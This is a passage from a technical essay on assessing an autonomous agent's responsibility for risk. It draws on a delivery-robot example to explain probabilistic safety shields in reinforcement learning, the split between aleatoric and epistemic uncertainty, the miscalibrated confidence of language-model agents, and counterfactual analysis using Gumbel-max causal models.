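The choice of probabilities also matters. Suppose again that the bridge's 0.10 chance of a skid comes entirely from ice on one morning in ten. A robot that brakes then has a 0.6 probability of causing harm on the bridge on icy mornings and a 0.01 probability on dry ones. On the detour, the probability is 0.0218 on both.

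A robot without a thermometer can only use the bridge's average risk, 0.069, so it should take the detour every day. Yet the bridge is the safer route on nine mornings out of ten. A judge who used the true probabilities would criticise the robot on those mornings, even though it was following the best policy available to it. A judge should therefore evaluate a decision by its risk given what the agent could have known.

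This includes what the agent could easily have found out. If the robot has a thermometer, it can take the bridge on dry mornings and the detour on icy ones, with a harm probability of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.0218 = 0.0112. If it takes the detour every day without reading the thermometer, it adds about 0.0106 to the probability of harm. Baron and Hershey point out that an argument for gathering more information is equally good whether things turn out well or badly, though people are more likely to notice it after a bad outcome.

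### When the agent chooses at random

The habitual robot brakes in 80% of skids and accelerates in the rest. Accelerating has an excess risk of 0.3. But the robot did not control which action was drawn from its policy, just as it did not control the ice, and another robot with the same policy might have braked.

We could instead attribute the expected risk to the policy before the action is drawn. This gives 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 in every skid. Luck then adds 0.24 when the robot accelerates and subtracts 0.06 when it brakes. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) measures risk this way. In one of its examples, an agent chooses with equal probability between an action that adds no risk and one that adds 0.09. The paper attributes a risk of 0.045 to the agent, whichever action is drawn.

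This seems right for judging a policy, because the robot's maker chose the one-in-five chance of accelerating and could have removed it. It is not too lenient on the robot, since the charge also applies to every skid in which the robot happened to brake. But if the robot could check the action it has drawn and replace it, carrying out a dangerous one would be a further decision, and the robot should be charged the full 0.3.

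### Blocking risky actions in advance

A decision's risk exists before its result, so a program can act on it in time. A shield is a program that checks an agent's options and blocks the dangerous ones. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, designed one for environments where no action may be completely safe. It calculates the chance of harm after each action, assuming that every later action is the safest available, and allows action a in state s if

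δ · E[h*(s′) | s,a] ≤ h*(s).

The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows every action. With δ = 0.5 it allows actions up to twice as dangerous as the safest one.

This is a relative threshold, based on a ratio. A shield can also limit the difference between the two probabilities, or set an absolute limit on the chance of harm. The three rules give very different results for the delivery robot.

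| Rule | Detour | Bridge | Brake in a skid | Accelerate in a skid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most twice the lowest risk | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| At most 0.05 above the lowest risk | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| At most 0.05 in total | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The ratio rule blocks the bridge, which adds 0.0472 to the risk, but allows the robot to accelerate in a skid, which adds 0.3. This is because the rule permits larger increases in risk when the lowest available risk is higher. If the lowest risk is zero, it blocks every action that carries any risk. The absolute rule leaves a skidding robot with no permitted action, which is why Jansen and colleagues chose a relative one. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a compromise in which the shield uses an absolute limit as long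 as some action meets it, and otherwise allows only actions close to the safest.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man, where it estimated the chance that a ghost would catch the player within ten steps. In a small maze with one ghost, a learning agent won 4% of its training games without the shield and 84% with it. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the shield raised the win rate only from 1% to 7%, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player. In a simulated warehouse where forklifts could collide in narrow corridors, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

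In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) set absolute limits on the chance that a simulated drone would crash within 20 steps while delivering a package among buildings in the wind. The limits were 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower limits led to fewer crashes during training, but with a limit of 0 the drone took a longer route and earned less reward. With the other two limits, it flew between the buildings and learned faster than a drone without a shield. The calculated chance of a crash is only as accurate as the shield's model of the world, which may leave out a danger.

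*Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2023) shows that limiting the probability of harm under the agent's own policy can also make learning unstable. An action may meet the limit only because the agent would act cautiously afterwards. If the agent then starts choosing it regularly, its later behaviour becomes riskier and the action no longer meets the limit. The agent stops choosing it and becomes cautious again, and the cycle can repeat.

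Checking each step separately does not limit the total risk. Könighofer and colleagues imagine an agent that chooses, at each of four steps, between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of harm, with a 10% limit on risk for the whole run. A shield that considers only future risk allows the risky action every time, because the agent could still choose only safe actions afterwards. An agent that always takes the risky action has a 34% chance of causing harm. A stricter shield would also count risks already taken, even if they had caused no harm, and so would allow the risky action only once. Könighofer and colleagues prefer the first kind, partly because the second is hard to compute, but enforcing a limit on the whole run requires counting those past risks.

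Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always enforce such a limit without sometimes interfering with an agent that already respects it. Suppose a fair coin sends an agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and an action that always causes harm, and the limit is 50%. An agent that would choose the harmful action only in the first room is within the limit, while one that would choose it in both rooms exceeds it. Both agents choose the harmful action in the first room, so a shield that observes only that choice can't distinguish them.

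They therefore built shields from records of earlier runs, adding a permission only if the total risk stayed within the limit. In a simulated power-management task, an agent that ignored safety had a 47.9% chance of a bad outcome. With a 1% limit, a shield based on differences in risk left this chance unchanged, while one built from records reduced it to 1.0% and allowed 79% of the agent's actions. In a slippery corridor with a 10% limit, the difference-based shield was too strict and allowed only 2% of the actions, while the shield built from records allowed 20% and kept the chance of harm at exactly 10%.

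## Randomness and ignorance: aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The calculations so far have mostly used known probabilities. A real agent has to estimate them, so its uncertainty about harm can come from its own ignorance as well as from chance in the environment.

**Aleatoric uncertainty** (from *alea*, Latin for a game of dice) is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent's model of the environment were exactly right. **Epistemic uncertainty** (from *episteme*, Greek for knowledge) comes from not knowing which model is right, and more data can often reduce it. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drawing the ace of spades. With a complete, shuffled deck, the chance is 1 in 52 and the uncertainty is all aleatoric. If cards may be missing or duplicated, there is also epistemic uncertainty,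 which shrinks with each card drawn.

Someone who knows nothing about the second deck might still answer "1 in 52". Manchingal and colleagues conclude that a single probability distribution cannot fully express ignorance, and recommend sets or ranges of probabilities instead. *It's all in your head* (2026) defends the opposite view, that every probability is a rational degree of belief, even when chance causes the uncertainty. A common compromise is to use ordinary probabilities but keep several models and compare their forecasts.

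### Two ways to split a forecast

Suppose that model m gives harm the probability p_m, that the analyst trusts all the models equally, and that their average forecast is p̄. Entropy measures how uncertain a forecast is. For an event with probability p it is

Ent(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, and zero when p is 0 or 1. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe the standard way to divide it. For harm, the formula is

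Ent(p̄) = E_m[Ent(p_m)] + I(H; m).

The first term on the right is aleatoric. It is the average uncertainty about harm that would remain if the analyst learned which model was correct. The second term, the mutual information between harm and the model, is epistemic. It is the average amount by which learning the correct model would reduce uncertainty about harm.

The law of total variance gives a similar split:

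p̄(1 − p̄) = E_m[p_m(1 − p_m)] + Var_m(p_m).

The aleatoric part is now the average variance within the models, and the epistemic part is the variance between their forecasts. The table shows the results of both formulas for two groups of models with the same average forecast.

| | Five models all give 0.5 | Three models give 0 and three give 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
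| Aleatoric entropy | 1 bit | 0 |
| Epistemic entropy | 0 | 1 bit |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aleatoric variance | 0.25 | 0 |
| Epistemic variance | 0 | 0.25 |

The two cases call for different responses. If every model predicts a 50% chance of harm, the agent should look for another route. If half the models predict certain harm and the other half predict none, a trial run with nobody nearby would be very useful, because a single crossing would show which half is wrong.

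The epistemic share of the variance can look misleadingly small when harm is rare. Suppose one model puts the chance of a skid on the bridge at 0.05 and another at 0.15. If the robot brakes in every skid, the forecasts of harm are 0.0395 and 0.0985, with an average of 0.069. One forecast is 2.5 times the other, but the difference between them accounts for only about 1.4% of the total variance. The rest comes from the difficulty of predicting a single rare event, which would remain even if its exact probability were known. An engineer deciding whether to collect more data should look at the range of forecasts as well as the epistemic share.

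### How learning agents estimate both kinds

A return can take many values, so some reinforcement learning programs predict its whole distribution instead of only its average. They often do this by predicting quantiles, such as the values below which the return falls in 10%, 20% or 30% of cases.

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine these predictions with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task. If y_i(θ) is the i-th quantile predicted by a network with parameters θ, their two estimates are

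epistemic variance = E_i[Var_θ(y_i(θ))],

aleatoric variance = Var_i(E_θ[y_i(θ)]).

The epistemic variance measures how much the networks disagree about each quantile. The aleatoric variance measures how widely the quantiles spread after averaging each one across the networks. The two add up to the total variance.

This differs slightly from the variance split above. Suppose one network predicts quantiles of −1 and 1, and another predicts −3 and 3. The total variance is 5. Both networks predict a mean of zero, so all 5 would be aleatoric under the earlier formula. Clements and colleagues count 1 as epistemic, because the networks predict different spreads of returns.

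They show that two networks are enough for unbiased estimates of both uncertainties. Half the average squared difference between the two networks' quantiles estimates epistemic uncertainty, and the covariance between those quantiles estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The spread of a single network's quantiles would be a poor estimate of aleatoric uncertainty because it also includes that network's errors.

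Clements and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with a cliff. The agent lost 1 point per step and earned 10 for reaching the goal. On the ledge, wind had a 5% chance of knocking the agent off. The route along the ledge had an expected return of 4.8, and the safe route always returned 4. An agent that ignored risk learned to use the ledge. Another agent subtracted half the estimated aleatoric standard deviation from the value of each action, and it learned to take the safe route. Over 30 training runs, it fell less often than any of the other agents. A third agent used the same penalty but estimated the standard deviation from the spread of one network's quantiles. It overestimated the noise, took longer to find the safe route and fell more often while learning.

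High variance coincided with danger on this ledge, but it does not always. The same penalty would also discourage an action with a small chance of an unusually good result.

Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, use similar estimates to choose which past experiences an agent should study again. The usual method favours experiences that the agent predicted badly. If an outcome is random, however, the prediction errors stay large however often the agent studies it. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues give each experience the priority

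½ log(1 + epistemic variance / aleatoric variance).

One test had five options with the same average reward but noise with standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1. If every option has an epistemic variance of 1, the steadiest gets more than 20 times the priority of the noisiest. The usual method kept returning to the noisy options, while the new one estimated the average rewards more accurately. On 57 Atari games, the new method also achieved a higher median score than the same ensemble with the usual priorities, though it did worse in a few games, including Breakout.

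Disagreement between networks can be a misleading measure of ignorance, because the networks may all make the same mistake. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues therefore add the squared distance between the average prediction and the target. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that some kinds of training make the networks agree even though ignorance remains. In one experiment, their disagreement shrank about a thousandfold while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed the same. With other kinds of training, the disagreement mainly reflects the networks' random starting values.

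### Chance and ignorance do not match environment and agent

An agent can be responsible for aleatoric uncertainty and blameless for epistemic uncertainty. It can choose to walk along a windy ledge, and it can be ignorant of something that nobody could have found out. The agent's own random choices also add to aleatoric uncertainty. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) counts these choices as aleatoric, together with random transitions and rewards. When the habitual robot skids, for example, harm has a variance of 0.2244, of which 0.0144 comes from the robot's random choice between braking and accelerating.

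A friction sensor that the robot can read before choosing a route can separate these cases. The sensor shows "slippery" on 90% of icy mornings and 5% of dry ones. As before, the bridge is icy on one morning in ten, and a robot that brakes in every skid has a harm probability of 0.6 on the icy bridge, 0.01 on the dry bridge and 0.0218 on the detour.

The best policy is to take the detour when the sensor shows "slippery" and the bridge when it does not. The sensor shows "slippery" on 13.5% of all mornings and misses the ice on 1%. The remaining 85.5% are dry mornings without a warning, so the harm probability is

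0.135 × 0.0218 + 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.855 × 0.01 = 0.0175.

A robot that never reads the sensor and takes the bridge every day has a harm probability of 0.069, which we can build up in four steps. A robot that always knew whether there was ice would have a harm probability of 0.0112. The sensor's mistakes raise this to 0.0175. Without the sensor, the best policy is to take the detour every day, which raises it to 0.0218. Taking the bridge every day instead raises it to 0.069.

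| | The robot could not have avoided it | The robot could have avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | **Known dice:** the risk that remains even with full knowledge of the ice (0.0112) | **Avoidable dice:** the extra risk of taking the bridge instead of the detour (0.0472) |
| Ignorance | **Ignorance nobody could have cured:** the sensor's mistakes (0.0063) | **Ignorance the robot could have cured by looking:** the sensor it did not read (0.0043) |

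The agent-induced part is the right-hand column, which totals 0.0515 and includes both chance and ignorance. "Nobody" here means nobody with only this sensor. The robot's maker could perhaps have fitted a better one.

Reading the sensor lowers the risk by 0.0043 for a robot that acts on what it sees. A robot that would take the bridge whatever the sensor showed gains nothing from reading it. If reading the sensor also added more than 0.0043 to the risk, for instance by making the robot stop in traffic, the robot would do better not to read it.

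### Objections to the distinction

Whether an uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on the model and on what the analyst can observe. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) accordingly define uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatoric otherwise. An engineer without a sensor would therefore call uncertainty about ice on the bridge aleatoric, while one with a sensor on the same bridge would call it epistemic. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the boundary between the two a decision about where to stop refining the model.

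Researchers also disagree about the definitions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, discuss a learner that has ruled out every probability except 0 and 1, like the six models in the first table. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible if the term means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if it means the number of models that still fit the data, since only two are left. A third school measures epistemic uncertainty by how far a case is from the training data, so the answer depends on what data the learner has seen.

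Researchers also define aleatoric uncertainty differently. A straight line fitted to curved data will leave some error however much data is collected. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while others disagree because a curve could.

The two estimates can also be hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests of many methods in which the rank correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, a task meant for epistemic estimates.

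Young proves that the usual entropy formula for epistemic uncertainty can contradict the common definition, which is uncertainty that more data removes. Suppose robots have crossed one bridge thousands of times but have never used a second bridge. The second bridge is either always safe or always harmful, with equal probability, and crossings of the first give no clue as to which. The formula gives one bit of uncertainty about the second bridge, all of it epistemic. More crossings of the first bridge would never reduce this uncertainty, so by the common definition it is not epistemic, even though a single crossing of the second bridge would remove it.

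An agent can also turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty by acting. Lin and colleagues give the example of an unreliable web service. The noise in one answer is aleatoric from the agent's point of view, but the agent may be able to reduce it by asking again. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the uncertainty in an unclear request becomes reducible once a chatbot can ask what the user meant.

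New information can even create epistemic uncertainty. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and hides both from an agent. Seeing the first coin would not help the agent predict the second. If the agent then learns only that the coins match, seeing the first would reveal the second. The agent's uncertainty about the second coin is one bit both before and after it learns this, but if we treat the first coin as the unknown model, all of that uncertainty changes from aleatoric to epistemic.

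### Replies and a definition by excess error

One reply is to state which observations are allowed. Young divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can reduce and a part that only a different kind of data can reduce. With more logs of skids, for instance, the robot could estimate more precisely how often the bridge is icy, but it would need a sensor to find out whether the bridge is icy this morning. The labels still depend on the model and the available observations, but two people who agree on both can agree on the labels.

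Another reply is to define epistemic uncertainty as **excess prediction error**, the amount by which a forecast is worse than the best possible one. Suppose the true probability of harm is p, given everything the forecaster can observe, and the forecast is q. The expected squared error is

E[(H − q)²] = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term is the aleatoric part, the error that even a perfect forecaster would make, and the second is the epistemic part, the error beyond that. This decomposition avoids the dispute about how many models remain because it compares one forecast with the truth. It also detects errors that models share. If five models all give 0.5 for a bridge with a true harm probability of 0.069, their disagreement is zero but their excess error is 0.186. However, someone has to know or estimate p, which still depends on what the forecaster can observe.

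Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, apply this definition to machines that already have a conventional controller that plans with a fixed model, to predict whether reinforcement learning would do better. Their test first compares the controller with an imaginary one that knows every disturbance in advance. If that knowledge would help, the test then checks whether the model's errors depend on the state and action, since an agent can learn only errors that follow a pattern. Each step gives a score from 0 to 1.

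The table shows their results for balancing a pole on a moving cart. Lower costs are better.

| Disturbance | Value of perfect knowledge | Learnability | Cost with the conventional controller | Cost with the best learning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the velocity | 0.11 | Not tested | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Random noise in the whole state | 0.88 | 0.00 | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| Friction and bumps missing from the model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 104.2 | 96.3 |

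Noise in the whole state had a large effect but no pattern to learn, and none of the five trained agents beat the conventional controller. All five beat it when the uncertainty came from the missing friction and bumps. The size of an uncertainty's effect therefore does not show whether learning could reduce it.

### Confidence in language-model agents

Developers usually run one language model rather than an ensemble. Lin and colleagues point out that the epistemic term in the entropy formula is then zero, because it measures how much predictions differ between models. The formula therefore counts uncertainty from missing knowledge as chance.

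This could lead an agent to respond wrongly. If a request is ambiguous, the agent should ask the user. If it lacks a fact, it should look the fact up or leave the question to someone else. If a tool is unreliable, it should repeat the call or check another source. Lin and colleagues list two further sources of uncertainty: early errors that carry over into later steps, and confident mistakes passed on by other agents.

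Their experiments measured something simpler than either kind of uncertainty. At every step, an agent reported the probability that its whole task would succeed, and they compared this with how often it succeeded. A single probability cannot separate chance from ignorance, and the failures were ordinary task failures, not harms. One experiment used 300 questions from HotpotQA, which the agent answered by looking up articles. The other used ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, with a limit of 50 steps. The gaps in the table are average reported confidence minus the success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

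| Model and task | Success rate | Gap early in the episode | Gap late in the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four agents were badly overconfident late in the episode, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 reports. One likely reason is that successful episodes tend to finish early, so most of those still running eventually fail, and the agents did not lower their confidence enough to reflect this.

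In ALFWorld, the step number predicted an episode's success better than the agent's confidence did. Lin and colleagues measured how often each signal ranked a moment from a successful episode above one from a failed episode, where guessing would score 50%. The step number scored about 76% for Qwen and 77% for Llama. Qwen's reported confidence scored 53% and Llama's scored 29%, so Llama tended to be more confident when it was going to fail. Gemini's confidence was a better predictor than the step number on HotpotQA, where most episodes were too short for the step number to be informative.

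Multiplying the success rates of individual steps does not give a reliable forecast either. Suppose two steps both succeed if a coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step has a 50% chance of success, so multiplying gives 25%, but the chance that both succeed is 50%. Similarly, for Qwen in ALFWorld, multiplying the measured success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but the agent completed all 20 without an error in 62% of cases, because errors were concentrated in the same episodes.

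The agents were also confident when they first went wrong. At the step with the first error, Qwen's average confidence in its action was 0.86 and Llama's was 0.84. Only 10% of Qwen's episodes with an error and 8% of Llama's ended in success, so a monitor triggered by low confidence would often have reacted too late.

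## What would have happened with the same luck

Suppose the delivery robot takes the detour and skids anyway. The chance of a skid was 0.02 on the detour and 0.10 on the bridge, so the robot had chosen the better route. A cyclist hurt in the skid might still ask whether the bridge would have been safe that morning.

An engineer could answer that robots skid on 10% of bridge crossings. This is an **interventional** answer, which describes what happens on average if the agent acts differently. The cyclist wants a **counterfactual** answer, which describes what would have happened in this episode, with the same luck, if the robot had taken the bridge. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give medical malpractice as an example of a legal claim that requires a counterfactual answer. A patient has to show that the injury would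 not have happened "but for" the doctor's breach of the standard of care.

### Writing the luck into the model

Transition probabilities leave no way to keep the luck fixed, because they describe only how often each result occurs. A **structural causal model** makes the luck a variable of its own. For a decision process it has the form

S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t),  A_t = π(S_t).

Here U_t is the exogenous noise, the random input that determines the next state together with the current state and action. It is drawn afresh at each step, and the agent's action does not affect it. The function f is deterministic. If the policy is random, the action needs a noise variable too, and *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) includes one.

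For the robot's first step, U could be a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The robot skids on the detour if U is below 0.02 and on the bridge if U is below 0.10, which reproduces both transition probabilities. Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, describe the standard way to answer a counterfactual question with such a model:

1. **Abduction:** infer the noise from the episode. The robot skidded on the detour, so U was below 0.02.
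2. **Action:** change what the agent did. The robot now takes the bridge.
3. **Prediction:** run the model forward with the inferred noise. Since U is below 0.02, it is also below 0.10, and the robot skids.

Under this model, the bridge would certainly also have led to a skid. Fresh simulations of the bridge would produce a skid only one time in ten, because they would not recreate that morning's conditions. For this reason, Kazemi and Paoletti recommend counterfactuals when an episode is rare.

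### Three answers from the same probabilities

The example assumed that a low U makes both roads slippery. This would be right if cold weather caused the skids, with the detour freezing on the coldest 2% of mornings and the bridge on the coldest 10%. But the skids could also have separate causes, such as oil leaks that occur independently on each road. Or the risks could be opposed, for example if a gritting truck carries enough salt for only one road and the detour is slippery only on mornings when the truck has treated the bridge.

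The table shows what each noise model implies for 10,000 mornings.

| Where the robot would skid | Shared cause | Separate causes | Opposed causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On either route | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| Only on the detour | 0 | 180 | 200 |
| Only on the bridge | 800 | 980 | 1,000 |
| On neither route | 9,000 | 8,820 | 8,800 |
| **After a skid on the detour, chance that the bridge would also have led to one** | **100%** | **10%** | **0%** |

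In every column, the detour is slippery on 200 mornings and the bridge on 1,000. The robot can take only one route each morning, so an experiment can measure these two totals but not how often both routes are slippery on the same morning. All three models therefore fit the results of any experiment on this environment, however long it runs, but each gives a different answer to the cyclist.

Oberst and Sontag prove that the counterfactual answers, averaged over all the episodes an agent might have had, equal the interventional result. The noise models can therefore disagree only about which mornings would have gone differently. For example, if the robot reaches firm ground on the detour, the chance that it would have skidded on the bridge is 8.2%, 10% or 10.2%, depending on the noise model, but each model's average over all mornings is 10%.

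The same problem arises when outcomes are numbers. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a randomised drug trial in which average health is 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6. Alice received a dose of 4 and scored 5, well below average. If patients keep their rank at every dose, she would have scored 6.9 at a dose of 6. If the ranks reverse, so that the patients who do worst at one dose do best at the other, she would have scored 12.6. The trial results fit both assumptions equally well.

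Counterfactual questions can have a unique answer under further assumptions. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) recounts a theorem that they do if the noise is independent of the state and action and the next state strictly increases with the noise. An observed result then reveals how high the noise was. But we have to know that the environment meets these conditions. A learned model that predicts well is not enough, because models that fit the same observations can still disagree about counterfactuals, as *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) explains.

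### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max model

Some noise models seem less reasonable than others. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible next states. The agent took action a and reached state 2, and we want to know where action a′ would have led.

| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after a | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability after a′ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

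One way to generate these results is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per state, each as long as the state's probability, and pick the state whose segment contains a random number. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, reaching state 2 after action a means that the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. The same number would have led to state 3 after a′, or to state 4 if the order were 1, 2, 4, 3. The outcome we infer for a′ therefore depends on the arbitrary order of the states.

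The answer "state 3" is also odd. Changing the action leaves state 2 as likely as before and makes state 3 less likely, yet the outcome moves from 2 to 3. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition to rule this out, **counterfactual stability**. Let p be the probabilities under the actual action and p′ those under the alternative. If the agent reached state i, the counterfactual outcome cannot be another state j when

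p′_i / p_i ≥ p′_j / p_j.

The outcome can switch only to a state whose probability was multiplied by a larger factor than the observed state's. The factors here are 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so the agent would have reached either state 2 or state 4.

Their **Gumbel-max model** satisfies this condition. Each possible next state j has probability p_j and receives a random bonus g_j = −log(−log u_j), where u_j is a random number between 0 and 1. The next state is the one with the highest total of log p_j + g_j. The bonuses follow the Gumbel distribution, so each state j is chosen with probability exactly p_j. To answer a counterfactual question, a program draws many sets of bonuses and discards those that would not have produced the observed result. It then replaces the original probabilities with the new ones and records which state each remaining set selects. In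 the example, the agent stays in state 2 with probability 0.77 and moves to state 4 with probability 0.23.

The robot that skidded on the detour would certainly have skidded on the bridge with the same luck. Skidding had the highest total on the detour. Moving to the bridge multiplies the probability of a skid by 5 and slightly lowers that of firm ground, so skidding still has the highest total. Any other model that satisfies counterfactual stability leads to the same result, because the condition rules out a switch to firm ground.

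This certainty depends on how the analyst labels the states. The robot's world has one firm-ground state for both routes. If each route had its own, the Gumbel-max answer would fall to 5/(5 + 0.9), or about 85%. If each route also had its own skid state, the answer would be 10%, because nothing seen on the detour would affect the bonuses for the bridge. Relabelling the states changes nothing on the road. Counterfactual stability is a reasonable intuition, but Oberst and Sontag themselves say that data cannot test it.

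### Checking a treatment policy patient by patient

Oberst and Sontag used the model to look for mistakes in a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They built a simulator with four vital signs and three treatments. A patient died if at least three vital signs were outside the normal range at once, and went home when all four were normal and treatment had stopped. The simulated physician knew everything about the patients and chose the best treatment 95% of the time and a random alternative the other 5%.

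A program estimated the transition probabilities from 1,000 recorded patients and learned a new policy. Oberst and Sontag had deliberately hidden glucose levels and diabetes from it, so the new policy was worse than the physician's. Two standard evaluation methods, reweighting the recorded results and simulating new patients from the estimated probabilities, nevertheless rated it better.

The average over counterfactual episodes was just as optimistic because it used the same faulty probabilities. But the counterfactuals also showed which patients accounted for the predicted improvement. About 10% of the recorded patients had died under the physician's treatment but would probably have survived under the new policy, according to the model. In one such case, all five counterfactual episodes ended with a quick discharge because the policy stopped treatment, although a doctor with the full chart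 would immediately see that the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

The method was useful here even though nobody could check the counterfactuals. It identified particular patients to review, and the evidence against the policy came from their charts.

Tsirtsis and colleagues use the Gumbel-max model to look for decisions that would have been better in a recorded episode. Their program considers alternatives that change at most k of the agent's actions and finds the one with the best average result. It works backwards from the end and records the best achievable result for each state, number of steps left and number of changes left. If the Gumbel-max assumption is wrong, the recommended changes might not have helped.

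### Reporting a range

An analyst can avoid choosing a noise model by reporting the lowest and highest answers that any model allows. Let p be the probability of what happened and q the probability of the outcome in question under the other action. The noise values behind the actual result make up a share p of all possible noise, and those that would produce the other outcome make up a share q. The two groups overlap by at most the smaller of p and q, and by at least p + q − 1 if this is positive. Dividing by p gives

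max(0, (p + q − 1)/p) ≤ counterfactual probability ≤ min(1, q/p).

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) proves that these bounds are exact for Markov decision processes. The formula needs only two probabilities, whereas an earlier method had to consider every possible function from states and actions to next states. Even a world with five states and two actions has 5¹⁰ such functions, nearly ten million.

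After the skid on the detour, p = 0.02 and q = 0.10, so the range runs from 0 to 1 and the cyclist learns nothing from it. If the robot instead takes the bridge and skids there, p = 0.10 and q = 0.02, so the chance that the detour would also have led to a skid is at most 0.2.

The same reasoning extends to a whole accident. Suppose the robot takes the bridge, skids, brakes and hits someone. On the detour, it would have skidded with a probability of at most 0.2, and braking with the same noise would then have led to the same collision. If it had reached firm ground instead, the chance of harm would have been at most 0.01/0.6, or 0.017. The total chance of harm on the detour is therefore at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.017 = 0.213. Whichever noise model is right, the detour would have prevented this accident with a probability of at least 0.78.

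The figure of 0.78 is far higher than the bridge's excess risk of 0.0472 because it is also based on the robot having skidded, which was five times as likely on the bridge. In general, the upper bound q/p is low when the agent's action made the bad result much more likely than the alternative would have, so the range tends to be most useful for risky choices.

Lally and colleagues narrow their ranges with two optional assumptions. The first is counterfactual stability. Under the second, which they call counterfactual monotonicity, an observed outcome cannot be less likely in the counterfactual than it ordinarily is, and an outcome that was possible but did not occur cannot be more likely. They added the second because the Gumbel-max model can violate it. In one of their examples, an agent could have reached either of two states with equal probability but reached a third. This is no evidence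 about which of the two is more likely elsewhere, yet the Gumbel-max model raises the probability of one of them from 0.6 to 0.65.

For the skid on the detour, the assumptions replace a range of 0 to 1 with a certain "yes", without any new evidence. On average, they made much less difference. The table shows results for five test environments. A range with a width of 0 would give a single answer, and a width of 1 would give no information. GridWorld and Frozen Lake are small navigation tasks, and Aircraft is a control task.

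| Environment | Average width, no assumptions | Average width, both assumptions | Time for the bounds | Time for Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, less random | 0.100 | 0.082 | 0.26 s | 56 s |
| GridWorld, more random | 0.646 | 0.552 | 0.34 s | 55 s |
| Frozen Lake | 0.359 | 0.307 | 0.40 s | 100 s |
| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.180 | 7.0 s | 74 s |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.138 | 688 s | 2,940 s |

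The more random GridWorld has by far the widest ranges, so the method is least informative in the environment where luck matters most. These widths are for single steps, and the uncertainty can grow over an episode.

Lally and colleagues then looked for the actions with the highest worst-case reward across the range of noise models. In the more random GridWorld, these actions had an average worst-case reward of −81, compared with −230 for actions chosen with the Gumbel-max model. In Sepsis, the average was 1,660, compared with −85.

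### When the probabilities are estimates too

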